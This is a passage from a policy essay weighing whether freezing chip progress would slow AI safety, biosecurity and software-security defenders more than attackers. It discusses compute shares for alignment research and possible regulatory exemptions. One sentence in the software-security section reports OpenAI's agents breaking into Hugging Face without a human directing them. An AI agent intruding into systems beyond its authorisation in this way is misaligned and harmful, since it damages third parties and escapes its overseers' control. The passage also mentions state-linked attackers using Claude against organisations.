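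Capability research also needs a lot of chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small part of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A frontier company must spend heavily on experiments to learn which of many plausible directions work. If its safety experiments stay as small as those of Chen and colleagues, *a* is larger than *b* for AI and slower chips improve the balance, but this advantage disappears if safety work comes to need experiments as large as those in capability research.

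### How much compute goes to safety?

How a company allocates its chips probably matters more to alignment research than Moore's Law does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. The team lasted less than a year. When Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

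There is little public evidence about how much compute now goes to safety research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of staff and concluded that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcount is a poor guide to compute, especially now that one person can direct many agents, but it suggests that safety gets a small share of the companies' resources.

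Suppose safety research gets 1% of an AI company's compute. Epoch AI estimated from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 1% share would have given its safety researchers 17,000. Raising the share to 2% would double that at once, whereas better chips would take about 1.7 years to double the compute a fixed budget buys. Managers could therefore protect safety research from a chip freeze for several years by moving a few per cent of their hardware. They might not do so, since chips would be scarcer and every other team would want them too.

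### Engineered diseases

Computing has often been the quick part of medical research. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it in December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of the intervening eleven months, and faster chips would have saved little of that time.

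Some defensive biology does use a lot of computation. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps scientists find where a drug might attach. DeepMind trained the final version in about eleven days on hardware roughly as fast as eight H100s. Even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, the training used less than 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's draft agreement would not require permission for it.

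Newer biological models are far larger. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model has 40 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which implies that training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Arc would have needed an exception to the draft's upper limit to train it. Scientists have used Evo models to design viruses that kill bacteria, which could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

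The same knowledge could help an attacker, so Arc left viruses that infect people, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. A freeze would hold back later models of this type for everybody, and it is hard to tell which side would lose more. An attacker also needs laboratory skill and materials, which depend little on chips, so *a* may be low. But much of the defence doesn't depend on chips either. Governments can store vaccines and protective equipment, improve ventilation, monitor sewage for new diseases and build spare factories.

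These measures take years of ordinary work, so any delay in the danger leaves more time to complete them. A chip freeze would help only if it postponed the disease, perhaps by holding back AI systems that could guide an inexperienced attacker. It would not stop attackers who already have the necessary skills, and defenders would face them with weaker design tools.

### Software security

In software security, attackers and defenders use nearly the same tools. In August 2025, DARPA, an American military research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. If chips keep improving at the present rate, that cost could fall to about $21 in five years. A freeze on chip progress would prevent this saving, though better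 algorithms could still lower the cost.

Attackers would lose the same saving. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them to. When both sides rely on the same models, *a* and *b* are probably close, and the amount of hardware has little effect on the balance between them.

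Defenders have one advantage in that they can use compute to examine their own code before they release it. Their bigger problem is getting fixes installed. Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A few more weeks might have helped those hospitals, but more computing power would not have helped them much.

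A chip freeze would supply only a little of that time. If a new generation of models that can find unknown flaws now appears every six months, a freeze would lengthen the interval to about seven, giving hospitals and power companies an extra month to install fixes before the next generation finds more flaws. Giving defenders early access to each new model could gain them as much time without restricting the chip industry.

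### Could defenders keep better chips?

If slower chips hurt useful research, a natural remedy is to exempt the people who do it. Whether this can work depends on what the government has restricted.

| What the government restricts | What it could still offer defenders |
|---|---|
| Research on better chips | A larger share of chips with existing designs |
| The number of chips made | First claim on each year's output |
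| Who may buy advanced chips | Licences to buy them |
| Large training runs | Permission for particular runs |

An exemption for defenders would help them least under a halt in chip research, because no better chips would exist for anyone to buy. A government could license one laboratory to keep improving chips for defenders, but that would mean the research had not stopped. The laboratory's designs could create an overhang if they leaked or the policy ended, and its chips would be very expensive because it would make so few.

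Using more of the old chips could partly make up for the lack of better ones. After a five-year freeze, a dollar would buy about a seventh of the compute it would otherwise have bought. If defensive research used 1% of the world's AI compute, its share would have to rise to about 7% to compensate. That seems possible, since Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI development, and governments could redirect some from advertising or entertainment. Using more chips would fail for any defence that needs a large share of the world's AI compute, or that needs faster chips because its work can't be split among many.

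Exemptions fit limits on use much better. Scher and colleagues want their draft to preserve today's safe uses of AI, and they hope that tamper-resistant controls on chips will later allow more kinds of safe work with fewer inspections. A search like those of Chen and colleagues takes less than 10^21 FLOP of training, far below the draft's monitoring threshold. But the draft also restricts research on better training methods, so officials would have to decide whether a new alignment technique counted as one.

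They would find that decision difficult. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a standard alignment technique. It made language models less likely to produce harmful text and much more useful to customers. The 2023 essay against a pause cites this technique to argue that alignment and capability are almost inseparable. Every AI company could describe some of its work as defensive, and so could an army looking for flaws in a rival's software.

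Beyond asking for a description, a regulator could require defenders to publish their methods, work in supervised data centres and train only small models. Those conditions would suit Chen and colleagues but be of little use to a company trying to build the most powerful system. Research on viruses or unpatched software can produce results that are dangerous to publish, so those fields would need inspectors with security clearance instead. The conditions would also exclude alignment researchers who need to study the largest models. They would probably have to get access through the few companies that own such models, where safety teams already compete with product teams for chips.
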